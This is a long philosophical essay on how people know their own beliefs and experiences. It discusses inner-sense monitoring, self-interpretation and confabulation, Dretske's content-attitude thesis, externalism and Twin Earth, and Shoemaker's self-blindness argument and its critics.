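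Another problem is that people use RED when they see nothing red. A woman lying in the dark can plan to paint a door red, and her concept then carries no information about a present experience of red. Aydede and Güzeldere therefore limit their claim to cases in which an experience prompts the use of the concept. But to know that she is having an experience of red, she must use the phenomenal concept in these cases and not when she is merely planning. Perhaps she does so because the experience causes her to apply the concept to herself. The account would then need a reliable mechanism of roughly the kind that Nichols and Stich were unable to describe, and the double information in RED does not provide one by itself.

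The proposal also does not extend to belief. The mother's beliefs that the dog is loose and that seven is prime share no sensory quality from which she could form a concept of believing. Aydede and Güzeldere accept this and hold that people acquire the concepts of belief and representation by learning about others, and only then can apply them to themselves.

### Sellars's story about Jones

In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars told a story about how people might have acquired concepts of thoughts. He imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and about one another's behaviour, including speech, but had no words for inner states. A genius named Jones notices that people often behave intelligently even when they say nothing. To explain this, he proposes that episodes rather like silent speech, which he calls thoughts, go on inside people and cause what they do. He teaches this theory to his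 companions, who use it to explain one another's behaviour.

They then begin to apply the theory to themselves. At first a man named Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" only on the kind of evidence that others have, such as seeing himself pick up his cloak. But his companions can train him by encouraging him to say that he has a certain thought when his behaviour shows that he has it. Eventually he can say so correctly without observing his own behaviour, and can therefore use a word from the theory to report his own thoughts.

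The story suggests a source for the words that Nichols and Stich's mechanism adds. "Believe" would get its meaning from a theory of why people act as they do, which would explain why the mother means the same thing by it when she talks about herself as when she talks about her neighbour. She need not use the theory, or any inference, each time she reports a belief, just as a doctor who learned what a fracture is from a textbook may later see one at a glance on an X-ray. After Dick's training, something in his brain must lead from his thoughts to his reports of them, and this could well be a monitoring mechanism.

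Many psychologists have drawn a stronger conclusion. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, quoted by Nichols and Stich, hold that we only seem to perceive our own mental states directly, and that we know them through the same theory we use to understand other people's. Nichols and Stich reply that if a person could apply the theory only to her behaviour and memories, she could hardly say what she was thinking while sitting still. In experiments described by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, people think aloud as they multiply 36 by 24, and researchers can compare their reports with the steps the problem requires. In another study, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, and their reaction times varied with the number of letters they reported.

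Gopnik and Meltzoff could say that the theory of mind also receives information directly from the Belief Box and the Desire Box. Nichols and Stich ask what would then be left for the theory to do. One answer is that it supplies the concept of belief. Nichols and Stich come close to accepting this when they allow that "bel" may turn into "believe" as the child's theory of mind develops.

### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

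Peter Carruthers thinks people know their own beliefs, intentions and decisions by interpreting themselves with the same faculty they use to understand others. This faculty has no direct access to the Belief Box, but besides outward behaviour it can use what the senses and the imagination produce, including feelings, mental pictures and silent speech. This largely answers the point about sitting still. Someone who runs silently through the letters from L to T is producing inner speech, which on Carruthers's view she can hear and interpret. His view is therefore compatible with the experiments that count against relying on behaviour alone.

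The main evidence for his view is that people confabulate, meaning they sincerely give false accounts of their own minds. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) argues that people credit themselves with thoughts they almost certainly never had, and that these mistakes match the ones they make about other people. This match would be surprising if people could simply detect their own thoughts.

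Nichols and Stich discuss a 1966 experiment in which Nisbett and Schachter gave people increasingly strong electric shocks. Some of them first took a placebo pill and were told it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, so they could blame the pill for symptoms that the shocks produced. In a 1977 review of the experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that these people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. Yet only 3 of the 12 people in the pill group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical subject guessed that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

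Nichols and Stich reply that these people were wrong about why they did something, not about which mental states they were in. On their view, people work out the causes of their own behaviour by reasoning that depends on the theory of mind, so an incomplete theory should lead to mistakes. The monitoring mechanism could still be detecting each person's beliefs and desires correctly. The reply seems right about most of the subject's explanation, since nobody can detect the effect of a pill by monitoring beliefs. It less clearly covers the question of whether he had attributed his symptoms to the pill. If he consciously thought "that's the pill", he should have been able to detect the thought. If the attribution was never a conscious thought, he may have been right to deny it, given how he understood the question.

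Better evidence for Carruthers comes from patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one of his examples, experimenters show the instruction "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain, and the patient gets up. The left half, which controls speech, did not receive the instruction. When the experimenters ask the patient why he got up, he says he is going to get a Coke. He seems to have invented this intention, and he reports it as confidently as other people report theirs.

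Nichols and Stich can explain this too, since they have always allowed that the theory of mind can also produce thoughts such as "I believe that p". A monitoring mechanism in the left half of the brain cannot copy a state that it cannot reach, so the patient interprets himself instead. According to the National Humanities Center essay, the evidence has forced defenders of direct access to hold that people have two methods of learning about their own thoughts. That makes the theory less simple, but having two methods is not unusual. A woman can tell whether her knee is bent by looking at it or by feeling it, and mistakes made by looking would not show that she can't feel it. But if the patient can't tell that he is interpreting himself, other people's sense that they just know what they think is poor evidence that they have a direct method.

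If Carruthers is right, knowing one's own beliefs requires concepts of mental states even more clearly than it does on the other accounts, because nobody can interpret a silent sentence as expressing a belief without understanding what a belief is. A creature without such concepts could have beliefs but could not know that it had them. People would also have less information about their own beliefs than they suppose. On Dretske's definition, the mother's silent sentence "the dog has got out" carries the information that she believes it only if she would not have said it to herself without believing it. But people also silently say things they don't believe, as when they rehearse lies, jokes and lines from plays.

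## Do we learn only what we think, or also that we think it?

When Suzy's mother silently says "the dog has got out", she may be expressing a belief or rehearsing what to tell the neighbours. The words have the same content either way, and they don't show what attitude she has to it. In his later work, Dretske relied on this difference between content and attitude to propose that people learn through introspection what they think, but not that they think it. On this view, if the mother knows that she is thinking at all, she learned it in some other way.

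Dretske's thesis is that a person can know what she is thinking without knowing that she is thinking it. Many people told him that this made no sense. His essay on the subject argues only that the thesis is intelligible, though he ends with some reasons for believing it.

### The telephone call

Harold rings his friend Clyde and says that he is going on holiday for two weeks. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers also like to ring him and imitate Harold, so well that he can't tell the difference. Clyde is sure that he is talking to Harold, and he is right, but he doesn't know it, because the same voice could have been a joker's. Dretske thinks that Clyde still knows what Harold said, because he heard Harold say it.

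Unlike Suzy with "what I think", Clyde understands the description "what Harold said" and rightly believes that it fits what he heard. A critic can still repeat the objection about scope and say that Clyde knows what the caller, Harold, said but doesn't know that it was Harold who said it. Dretske considers this standard too strict. He thinks someone can see that a neighbour's car has a flat tyre without knowing that it is the neighbour's car, as long as she reasonably and correctly believes it is. But he concedes the point for the sake of argument and changes the story.

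In the new version, Clyde becomes suspicious and traces the call to a telephone that only Harold can use. He now knows who rang from tracing the call, and what Harold said from listening. So even if a person can't know what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it, she may know the two things in different ways. She could know what she thinks by introspection, but have learned from parents, teachers or, Dretske suggests, Descartes that she has thoughts.

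In *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, Roche and Roche use Dretske's early work on emphasis to make the thesis more exact. Suppose Alex knows that a friend has collected an inheritance, and that the friend could have done so only by marrying. Alex also believes that the bride is Bertha, but only because two false beliefs happen to lead him to the right woman. Alex then knows that his friend *married* Bertha rather than merely living with her, but not that his friend married *Bertha* rather than Beatrice. What he knows depends on which alternatives his evidence excludes. Sawyer (2014), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge*, also extends an account of this kind from perception to self-knowledge.

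On this reading, the mother can know by introspection that she thinks the dog is *loose*, as opposed to asleep in the kitchen, but not that she *thinks* it is loose, as opposed to hoping or fearing that it is. This makes the thesis clearer but harder to believe. Clyde had to investigate to find out who was speaking, but people hardly ever have to investigate whether they believe something or only fear it.

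### Cookies, granola and coloured water

Dretske supports his thesis with the limits of perception and memory. He can see that there are cookies in the jar, but he doesn't think he can see that there is a material world, since a hallucinated jar could look the same. He remembers having granola for breakfast, but he doesn't remember that the past is real. He learns what is in his mind by introspection, given that he has one, just as he learns what is in the physical world by perception, given that there is one. He calls claims such as "there is a past" and "I have thoughts" limiting propositions, and he tends to doubt that anyone knows them.

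This requires Dretske to say that a person can know one thing, know that it entails another, and still not know the other. Roche and Roche quote his wine-tasting example. The look of a bottle is a reason to think there is some wine left in it, but not a reason to think that it doesn't contain coloured water, which would look the same. In Dretske's view, what lets the mother know that she thinks the dog is loose may likewise give her no reason to believe that she thinks.

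As Jäger's objection showed, Dretske's 1981 definition of information doesn't allow this. In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann therefore interprets the thesis using the idea behind *Conclusive Reasons*. On this interpretation, a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal would not have occurred had it not been so. If someone sees a table, she would not have that experience if the table were not there and as little else as possible were different, so her experience carries the information that there is a table. It doesn't carry the information that she is not a brain in a vat, deceived by a scientist, because such a brain would have the same experience.

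The analogies support Dretske's view more for the claim that one has a mind than for claims about particular attitudes. Whether the mother believes that the dog is loose or only hopes so is a specific question, more like whether she had granola or toast than whether there is a past. People can usually remember what they had for breakfast. Dretske would need a separate argument to show that they can't tell by introspection whether they have a belief or a hope.

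### Zombies, crocks and protopain

Dretske gives such an argument in his essay on zombies, by which he means creatures that resemble human beings but are not conscious of anything. He grants that his readers know they are not zombies and asks how they know it. He isn't concerned with whether zombies are possible.

A man watching his son do somersaults in the living room is aware of the boy and his movements. These would be the same if nobody were watching, so nothing the man sees shows that he sees it. If he shut his eyes, he would notice a difference, but the boy would not have changed. The difference is in the man's seeing, and we need to explain how he knows about that. Similarly, people can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it is not a texture they can feel.

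Being aware of a pain doesn't tell you that you are aware of it, even if no one can be in pain without feeling it and a zombie therefore can't have pains. To show why, Dretske invents the word "crock" for a rock that you see. Crocks can't exist unless you are conscious. If you close your eyes, the rocks remain but stop being crocks. Yet a crock looks exactly like a rock, so looking at one doesn't tell you that you are seeing it.

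He then uses the word "protopain" for what would be left of a pain if nobody were aware of it. On his theory, pain is a person's awareness of injury or stress in part of the body, and protopain is the injury or stress itself. Zombies and patients under anaesthetic can have protopain. Dretske claims that protopain has every property people are aware of when they are in pain. If so, they can't tell from anything they are aware of that they are feeling pain and don't merely have protopain.

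The example of crocks shows that something can depend on a person's awareness without revealing that it does, but it doesn't show that pains are like this. Someone whose leg hurts seems to be aware of the hurting as well as the injury, and an anaesthetic can stop the hurting while the injury remains. Dretske has to say that the hurting is either a feature of the injury or not something the person is aware of. Those who don't already accept his theory of pain have little reason to agree. The argument is more convincing about sight, because it is hard to name anything the man is aware of besides the boy and the room.

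One might answer that the man is aware of his own seeing. Dretske's reasons for denying this are his objections to inner sense. Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege*, extract a puzzle from his later papers, consisting of three claims that are all plausible but seem inconsistent:

- People have a privileged way of knowing about their own thoughts.
- Nobody knows anything without adequate evidence for it.
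- Nobody perceives her own mental states, or is aware of them in a similar way.

Dretske tries to keep all three claims by holding that we have privileged access to what we think, but not to the fact that we think it. Defenders of inner sense reject the claim that nobody perceives her own mental states. Burge and the reliabilists think that some self-knowledge needs no ordinary evidence.

### Why externalism seems to threaten self-knowledge

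Dretske had another reason to limit introspection to content. He was an externalist about content, meaning he thought that facts outside a person's head help determine what she thinks. In the best-known example, from Hilary Putnam, the lakes on a planet called Twin Earth contain twater, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth both say "water is wet". The woman is thinking about water and her double about twater, although nothing inside their heads distinguishes them.

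Dretske uses the example of peanuts. Suppose that thinking about peanuts requires some past connection with them, and that a person can know by introspection alone that she is thinking about them. Then it seems she could discover by introspection that there are or were peanuts, which nobody can do. Dretske answers that introspection tells her only that it is *peanuts* she is thinking about. It doesn't tell her that she is *thinking* about them, which is the fact that requires a history with peanuts.

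Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, argues that rejecting externalism would not remove the difficulty. Many philosophers who think content depends only on what is inside the head believe that a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role, meaning how it interacts with perception, other thoughts and action. But nobody can detect a thing's causal role just by inspecting it. Boghossian compares thoughts to coins that all look alike but whose value depends on which mint made them, so nobody could tell what a coin was worth by looking at it.

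Boghossian also argues that people can't know all their thoughts by inference. If justification requires a person to recognize which of her beliefs support a conclusion, she can infer that she has one belief only if she already knows that she has another. If she knows about that one by inference too, she needs to know about a third, and so on without end. Boghossian doesn't conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds. He thinks one of the available explanations must be right, but says he can't see which.

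### Burge's self-verifying thoughts

Tyler Burge, himself an externalist, denies that a person needs evidence about her thought to know what it is. The judgement "I am thinking that writing requires concentration", for example, makes itself true. The thought that writing requires concentration is part of the judgement, so nobody can make the judgement without thinking it.

The same reasoning applies to the two planets. If the woman on Earth judges that she is thinking that water is wet, her environment determines that both the thought and the judgement are about water. Her double's judgement and the thought it contains are both about twater. Both women are right, and neither had to examine the liquid on her planet.

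Boghossian objects that few judgements about one's own mind verify themselves in this way. A woman can judge that she *believes* writing requires concentration without believing it, and the same goes for desires and fears. The judgement "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" also doesn't contain the earlier thought, even if only a moment has passed. Boghossian considers such cases central, because people typically have a thought and then know what it was.

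Dretske agrees with Burge that a thought about a thought automatically has the right content, but says this leaves open how people know their attitudes. He seems to be right about belief and fear. But thinking, in the minimal sense of having a content in mind, is also an attitude. In this one case, the judgement guarantees the attitude as well as the content, because anyone who judges that she is thinking something is thinking it.

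Burge has another argument, which could cover beliefs too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, he holds that people are entitled to rely on their judgements about their own thoughts mainly because they can reason critically, which means reasoning while aware of their reasons as reasons. It would be absurd to assess whether one's beliefs support a conclusion without knowing what those beliefs are. This explains why critical reasoners must have self-knowledge, but not how they get it. The argument also doesn't apply to Suzy, who can hardly think about her beliefs as reasons if she lacks the concept of belief.

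### The man who changes planets

The woman could know that her thought is about water even though she can't tell water from twater. As Boghossian points out, people can know that a coin is a dime without being able to distinguish it from every possible counterfeit. They need to exclude only relevant alternatives, and twater is not normally one.

Boghossian therefore describes a case in which twater is a relevant alternative. Someone secretly moves a man back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, leaving him on each planet long enough for his concepts to change. Twater is then relevant in the same way that counterfeits are relevant when many are in circulation, whether or not anyone has noticed. The man could rule out twater only by investigating his surroundings, which he hasn't done. Boghossian concludes that the man doesn't know what he is thinking, let alone know it directly.

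Burge says the man does know, since his judgements about his present thoughts are true on both planets. But Burge admits that the man, if he later learned about the moves, might not know whether he had been thinking about water or twater the day before. Boghossian thinks this admission refutes Burge's view. If someone knows a thing on Monday and has forgotten nothing by Tuesday, he still knows it on Tuesday. The man has forgotten nothing, so if he doesn't know on Tuesday what he thought on Monday, he didn't know on Monday either.

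The best reply to the argument about relevant alternatives is that thoughts differ from coins. If a counterfeit replaced the dime, the belief that the coin is a dime would stay the same and become false. But if a thought about twater replaced the man's thought about water, his judgement about what he was thinking would change with it and remain true, so he can't make the mistake that excluding alternatives is supposed to prevent. He still can't compare Monday's thought with one he had on the other planet. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* treats that ability as a different kind of knowledge, and says that knowing what one is thinking does not seem to require it.

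The argument from memory does not account for the fact that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose a woman knows that she paid for her parking with a dime on Monday. On Tuesday a bank clerk mistakenly tells her that her purse was full of counterfeits. She still remembers everything about Monday, but she no longer knows that the coin was a dime. News of the moves could affect the man in the same way.

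For simplicity, Boghossian prefers a version of the story in which each move eventually replaces the man's old concept with a new one. This version offers another explanation of why the man later doesn't know that he was thinking about water. He has lost the concept of water, so he can no longer believe that he was thinking about water. His later ignorance doesn't show that he didn't know it when he had the concept.

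### Does a belief that can't be false count as knowledge?

These replies rely on the idea that the man knows what he is thinking because he can't be wrong about it. At a conference in Bielefeld, Thomas Hofweber, Thomas Grundmann and Frank Hofmann used a similar idea to answer Dretske's question about zombies. They argued that if zombies have no beliefs, nobody can falsely believe that she is not a zombie. That belief would then be perfectly reliable, so anyone who had it would know that she is not a zombie.

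Dretske, who regards himself as a reliability theorist, gives two answers. The first is that the argument works only for belief. A creature might have beliefs but no experiences, and could then falsely believe that it had them. The second is that even a reliable belief needs grounds to count as knowledge, a requirement we met in the example of the man who dreamed that there was iron in his blood.

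Grundmann later defended the proposal using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. On this account, someone knows something if her belief is true, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different. The belief that one has a mind meets the second condition, because a creature without a mind has no beliefs. Grundmann thinks it also meets the third, at least if having mental states automatically causes people to believe that they have them. The dreamer's belief about iron probably fails the third condition, since he could easily have had a different dream. But if everyone were born believing that their blood contained iron, Nozick's account would seem to count this as knowledge, and Dretske could repeat his objection.

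Grundmann's other argument uses Dretske's own account. On that account, knowledge requires information, and a state represents something only because of its history. Certain states in the brains of a frog's ancestors indicated that flies were passing, and this is why such states now make frogs snap at flies. Without that history, the states would neither represent anything nor make frogs snap. So the fact that they make frogs snap carries the information that they represent something. Similarly, the fact that a state is stored among a person's beliefs rather than her perceptions carries the information that it is a belief.

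One objection uses Donald Davidson's example of a swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates in a swamp. On Dretske's view of representation, the duplicate's states would represent nothing, because they would have the right effects but no history. Grundmann replies that this possibility is too remote to matter. Dretske himself says that perception can carry information about the world even though a demon could in principle deceive us.

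This reply seems fair, but it shows only that the information is somewhere in the system. On Dretske's account of knowledge, the information need not be accessible to consciousness, as Grundmann says, but it must cause the belief. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism could allow it to do so, since the mechanism treats beliefs and desires differently. If people have such a mechanism, the information that the mother believes the dog is loose, and doesn't just want it to be, can cause her to believe that she believes it. By Dretske's own definition, she would then know her attitude as well as its content. Dretske could resist this conclusion only by also requiring that the mother be aware of her grounds, as he might in response to Byrne.

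### Is awareness aware of itself?

Reliability doesn't settle how people know that they have experiences. Advaita Vedanta philosophers in India hold that awareness is self-luminous, and some Buddhists compare it to a lamp, which lights up both the room and itself. On this view, the man watching his son also has a constant background sense of being aware. He can't examine that sense as he examines the boy, but he may still be conscious of it, as he might be of an air conditioner's hum without attending to it.

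The sense of being aware answers Dretske in his own terms, because it is something the man is aware of that a zombie would lack. It is also a better candidate than pain, because a pain may seem to be a condition of the leg, which a zombie's leg could share. The sense of being aware doesn't seem to be a condition of anything outside the mind.

It is hard to establish whether there is such a sense. Dretske would say that he finds only the boy and the room. Defenders can answer that looking for awareness as though it were another object is bound to fail, but then a failure to find it counts neither for nor against the theory. Their main argument is that people obviously know that they are aware, and that nothing else explains how. This argument is weaker if some inner mechanism could explain how they know, even one that gave them nothing further to be aware of.

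If awareness is self-luminous, it is self-luminous in babies too. A baby would have the same background sense as its father but would be unable to think that it is aware of anything. The father knows *that* he is aware only because he also has the concept of awareness. Some defenders of self-luminosity regard the background sense as itself a kind of knowledge, but it would be a different kind from knowing that something is so.

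### What remains of the difference between Suzy and her mother?

Dretske's thesis leaves the conceptual requirement in place, and he says that infants and animals don't know they are conscious. But it implies that people can lack self-knowledge for a reason that has nothing to do with concepts. Suzy's mother has the concept of belief and applies it correctly to herself, but if Dretske is right, introspection may not give her the information that it applies. In that case, as far as introspection goes, she is like Clyde before he traced the call, who understood what it would be for the caller to be Harold but lacked the information that it was.

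The mother's position may be even worse than Dretske supposed. Roche and Roche explain that, in his later papers, Dretske says thinking something makes a person aware of a proposition, just as hearing from a friend that it is snowing in Miami does. He also says that propositions indicate nothing. The proposition that it is snowing in Miami, which may well be false, is no evidence that anyone reported it on the news. So the proposition that the dog is loose is no evidence that the mother thinks it.

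Roche and Roche object that in that case it is also no evidence that she thinks the dog is loose, as opposed to asleep. Suppose her neighbour knows that she is thinking something, and he happens to be thinking that the dog is loose. He is aware of the same proposition and has the same relevant background knowledge, yet he can't tell what she is thinking. So being aware of the proposition can't be how she knows. The obvious difference is that the thought in question is hers, but Dretske says that introspection doesn't reveal this. The argument seems right, and it means that Dretske can't maintain that people have privileged knowledge of content while denying them any introspective information about their attitudes.

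Roche and Roche recommend that Dretske's followers give up privileged knowledge altogether and keep only authority, in the sense that the mother is the best person to ask. Suppose that if anyone says yes when asked whether the dog is loose, there is a 90% chance that he or she believes it. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that the mother believes it if the neighbour does, and a 30% chance if he doesn't. If she says yes, the probability that she believes it is 90%. If someone asks the neighbour instead and he says yes, the probability that *she* believes it is only

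0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57, or 57%,

provided that his answer is relevant only as a sign of what he believes himself. Suzy has the same kind of authority about her own beliefs.

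## Can one have the concept of belief and lack knowledge of one's own beliefs?

If Roche and Roche are right, Suzy's mother is the best person to ask about her beliefs, but she has no privileged way of knowing them. Sydney Shoemaker argued, by contrast, that nobody who is rational and has the concept of belief could be limited to finding out what she believes in the way other people find it out.

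He called this imaginary condition self-blindness. A self-blind woman's intelligence and concepts are unimpaired, so she understands what beliefs are and can wonder whether she has a particular one. But she can find out only from evidence that is open to everyone, such as what she says and does. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, compares her to a colour-blind person who learns about colours from a book. She might learn from her packed suitcase that she believes she has a flight to catch.

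If people know their beliefs by inner sense, self-blindness ought to be possible, because a mechanism that detects beliefs could fail and leave a person's reason intact, just as eyes can. Shoemaker argues against any theory on which beliefs exist independently of our special way of knowing them, as trees exist independently of sight. He thinks all such theories imply that self-blindness is possible, and are therefore false if it isn't.

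### George and the rain

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, is that the sentence doesn't contradict itself and would be true of anyone in a windowless office who hadn't heard about the rain.

Shoemaker imagines a self-blind man called George. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

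1. George is rational and has the concept of belief, so he can see what is wrong with Moore's sentence.
2. He therefore avoids saying things of that kind.
3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it is raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. So nothing he says or does would reveal that he is self-blind.
5. But then we could not be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition.
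6. That is absurd, so self-blindness is impossible.

George would even say "I believe" in the same situations as other people, because he knows as well as anyone when to be cautious. In Parrott's example, someone who has lost his keys and has only a hunch about where they are says "I believe the keys are in my office" to avoid committing himself too firmly.

George's evidence might still lead him to reveal that he doesn't know his own beliefs. Suppose the cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, so George believes it is raining. He then notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. If a neighbour did this, George would conclude that she didn't believe it was raining. His evidence therefore seems to support both halves of Moore's sentence, and he ought to be visibly puzzled.

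Shoemaker replies that George must also consider what evidence he has about the weather. Someone who knows about the wet cat and the forecast but leaves without an umbrella has probably just mislaid it. Byrne and Paul object that having this evidence involves believing that the cat is wet. If George knows what evidence he has, he already knows some of his beliefs, and Shoemaker can't assume that about a self-blind man. The objection seems right, because although George might notice himself staring at the cat and infer that he knows it is wet, he might not always have such clues.

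### Could George be faking it?

Even if George always behaved as other people do, he might not have self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul suggest that Shoemaker may have described only a way to fake it. When someone asks George what he believes about the weather, he follows a rule about the world by looking out of the window and answering accordingly.

Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, thinks Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George could know his own beliefs from evidence available to others without being introspectively aware of them. An MIT seminar handout (2015) raises the related worry that if George seems as aware of his own mind as anyone else, perhaps the rest of us don't need a privileged method either.

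Shoemaker replies that if self-blind people would act exactly as we do, a separate mechanism for self-knowledge would make no difference to behaviour, and it would be strange for natural selection to have produced one. But red-green colour-blind people use other cues so successfully that, according to Byrne and Paul, nobody discovered the condition until 1798. This doesn't show that everyone else lacks colour vision. Colour vision is still useful because the other cues sometimes fail or take longer to use. An inner mechanism might be useful for the same reasons, with George's reasoning as a backup.

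Whether George is faking also depends on how he uses his rule. He may use it only to decide what to say, as an actor uses a script. Or he may use it in thought, as Byrne's rule requires, and so form true beliefs about his own beliefs without observing his behaviour. It is hard to see why a rational man would use the rule only for talking, unless the evidential objection to Byrne's rule troubles him. If he uses it in thought, Shoemaker is right that George can't remain self-blind, and this doesn't depend on his having an inner sense.

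### An examination and an umbrella

In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett denies that George would behave like everyone else. He agrees that George would avoid Moore's sentence, but thinks George could do so without knowing his own beliefs. People seldom assert what they don't believe. So if George asserted "It will rain, but I don't believe it will", that would be evidence that he believed it would rain, and hence that the sentence was false.

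Barnett compares this with a woman who has good evidence that she is extremely averse to risk. She takes a test with a heavy penalty for marking a false statement as true, and one of the statements is "I am extremely averse to risk." She thinks it is true, but she shouldn't mark it as true. Someone extremely averse to risk wouldn't take the chance, so marking it would be evidence that it was false.

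This explains why George avoids the whole of Moore's sentence but not why he would avoid its second half on its own. Suppose he takes a similar test in permanent ink. The first statement is "I do not believe that it will rain", and he must mark it before he reaches any statement about the weather. He believes that it will rain, but he has left his umbrella at home, so he infers that he doesn't believe it and marks the statement as true. Later he marks "It will rain" as true as well. Someone with ordinary self-knowledge would not have marked the first statement as true.

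In another of Barnett's cases, a vendor has only one kind of umbrella left to rent. It opens only if the customer did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George believes that it will rain, but his behaviour suggests that he is unsure, so he may well rent one. Anyone who knew that George believed it would rain would know that the umbrella was useless to him.

Shoemaker could answer that George should follow his own rule during the test and consider the weather before marking a statement about his beliefs. If he did, he would mark it correctly. But he could then find out what he believes without observing himself, so he would not be self-blind. Barnett's cases show that a self-blind person, if there could be one, would sometimes act differently from us, which is enough to undermine step 4. Barnett accepts that they don't show such a person is possible.

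### What would follow if self-blindness were impossible?

Shoemaker concludes that, in a rational person with the right concepts, the belief that she believes something contains the original belief as an essential part, rather than being a separate state causally linked to it. Matthew Boyle goes further and holds that believing something and believing that one believes it are the same state described in two ways. Philosophers call such views constitutive accounts because, on these views, being in one state is at least part of being in the other.

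On a constitutive account, Suzy's mother doesn't learn what she believes through a separate channel of information. Her belief that she believes the dog is loose still carries the information that she believes this, but only because it includes her belief that the dog is loose. For a similar reason, the kitchen thermometer's pointer can't fail to match what the thermometer represents. Suzy's mother differs from the thermometer because she has beliefs, concepts and reason, not because she has an additional way of detecting her own states.

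One objection is that the account would fill her mind with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, as Nichols and Stich's mechanism would if it ran all the time. Shoemaker avoids this if, as he sometimes suggests, a person only needs to be able to become aware of her beliefs when she reflects on them. Peacocke also objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if her original belief is simply part of her belief that she has it, she may seem from her own point of view to have no basis for thinking she has it.

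Even if self-blindness is impossible, constitutive accounts may not follow. Parrott grants that it is impossible, but suggests that this is because of what rationality requires, not because of what beliefs are. A competent pilot must be able to find out her altitude, but her altitude and her belief about it are still two different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brie Gertler gives defenders of inner sense a similar reply. They can say that a creature must have a working inner sense, or something equivalent, to count as rational. A rational creature then couldn't be self-blind, even though information about its beliefs reached it through a separate channel.

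### Peacocke on having the concept of belief

Christopher Peacocke explains the impossibility by what it takes to have the concept of belief. *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* (Speaks, 2004) introduces the idea with the word "and". Someone who has the concept of "and" finds it compelling to infer "the gate is open and the dog is loose" from "the gate is open" and "the dog is loose", and to infer each of these from the combined sentence. We wouldn't say that a person had the concept if he saw no reason to make these inferences. So we don't need to suppose that people have special access to the fact that "the gate is open and the dog is loose" implies "the dog is loose".

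Peacocke thinks that the concept of belief has conditions of this kind too. In Speaks's simplified version, someone has the concept only if:

- when she consciously judges something, she finds it compelling to think that she believes it, and does so because she has judged it; and
- when she thinks that someone else believes something, she commits herself to his being in a state that explains his thoughts and actions as her own belief would explain hers.

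George doesn't meet the condition about his own judgements, because he can judge that it is raining and feel no inclination to think that he believes it. So he lacks the concept of belief, which a self-blind person has by definition. Peacocke therefore doesn't have to treat a belief and the belief that one has it as one state in order to say that self-blindness is impossible.

This makes the conclusion depend heavily on what counts as having the concept. George can predict what his neighbours will do from what they believe, and he understands that they can be wrong. If we refuse to call his concept the concept of belief, we can give it another name and still ask why someone who has it should know his own beliefs. Sellars's Dick raises the same problem. A condition like Peacocke's for the concept of thinking would imply that Dick lacked that concept until his companions trained him. It seems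 at least as natural to say that he already had it and that training gave him a new way to apply it. The comparison with "and" is weaker here, because someone who rejected the inferences for "and" would have hardly any use for the word.

### Martin's question

For Peacocke, the mother's reason for thinking that she believes the dog is loose is her conscious judgement that it is loose. A pain can give someone a reason to judge that she is in pain without her first needing the premise that she is in pain. Similarly, the mother needs no premise about her judgement. It is rational for her to move from judging that the dog is loose to thinking that she believes it, because judging that something is so is the basic way of coming to believe it.

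Speaks reports an objection by Martin. When the mother judges that the dog is loose, she attends to the dog and not to herself. If her reason for thinking she believes this is evidence, it seems it must be evidence about the dog. But people can have excellent reason to think they believe something they have little reason to believe, and it is mysterious how facts about a dog could support a claim about a mind.

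Peacocke would answer that not every reason is evidence. He also points out that people respond to their attitudes without representing them. Someone who reasons from "the dog is loose" must treat it differently depending on whether she believes it or is supposing it for the sake of argument, but in both cases her premise is about the dog, not her attitude.

Martin thinks the puzzle remains because we still want to know why attending to the world should give someone knowledge of her own mind. He suggests that conscious thought may always involve some awareness of oneself. Speaks doubts this because consciousness seems possible without self-consciousness, and he thinks the suggestion comes close to bringing back inner perception.

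Annalisa Coliva makes a similar point about attitudes. She argues that the conscious thought "things will look up" feels the same whether it is a judgement or a wish. Conor McHugh replies that judging has a feeling of its own. Peacocke may not need that reply if the mother's mind can respond to the difference between judging and wishing without her feeling it. But then something in her has to respond to the difference, and Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism is an obvious candidate. Both accounts could be true. The mechanism would explain how she makes the transition, and Peacocke's conditions would explain why the result is a thought about *belief*.

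Peacocke's account also leaves out some ordinary cases. A man can say that he believes his name is Jeff without first consciously judging that it is. Peacocke says that the man is justified if he would be willing to make that judgement. As Speaks notes, this looks like the same kind of self-knowledge, so it is odd that it should need a different explanation.

### Burge on critical reasoning

Burge's argument from critical reasoning also connects rationality with self-knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, the argument rests on the premise that rational people ought to check whether their beliefs fit the evidence and one another, and correct those that don't. Since they can't do this without relying on judgements about what they believe, they are entitled to rely on those judgements.

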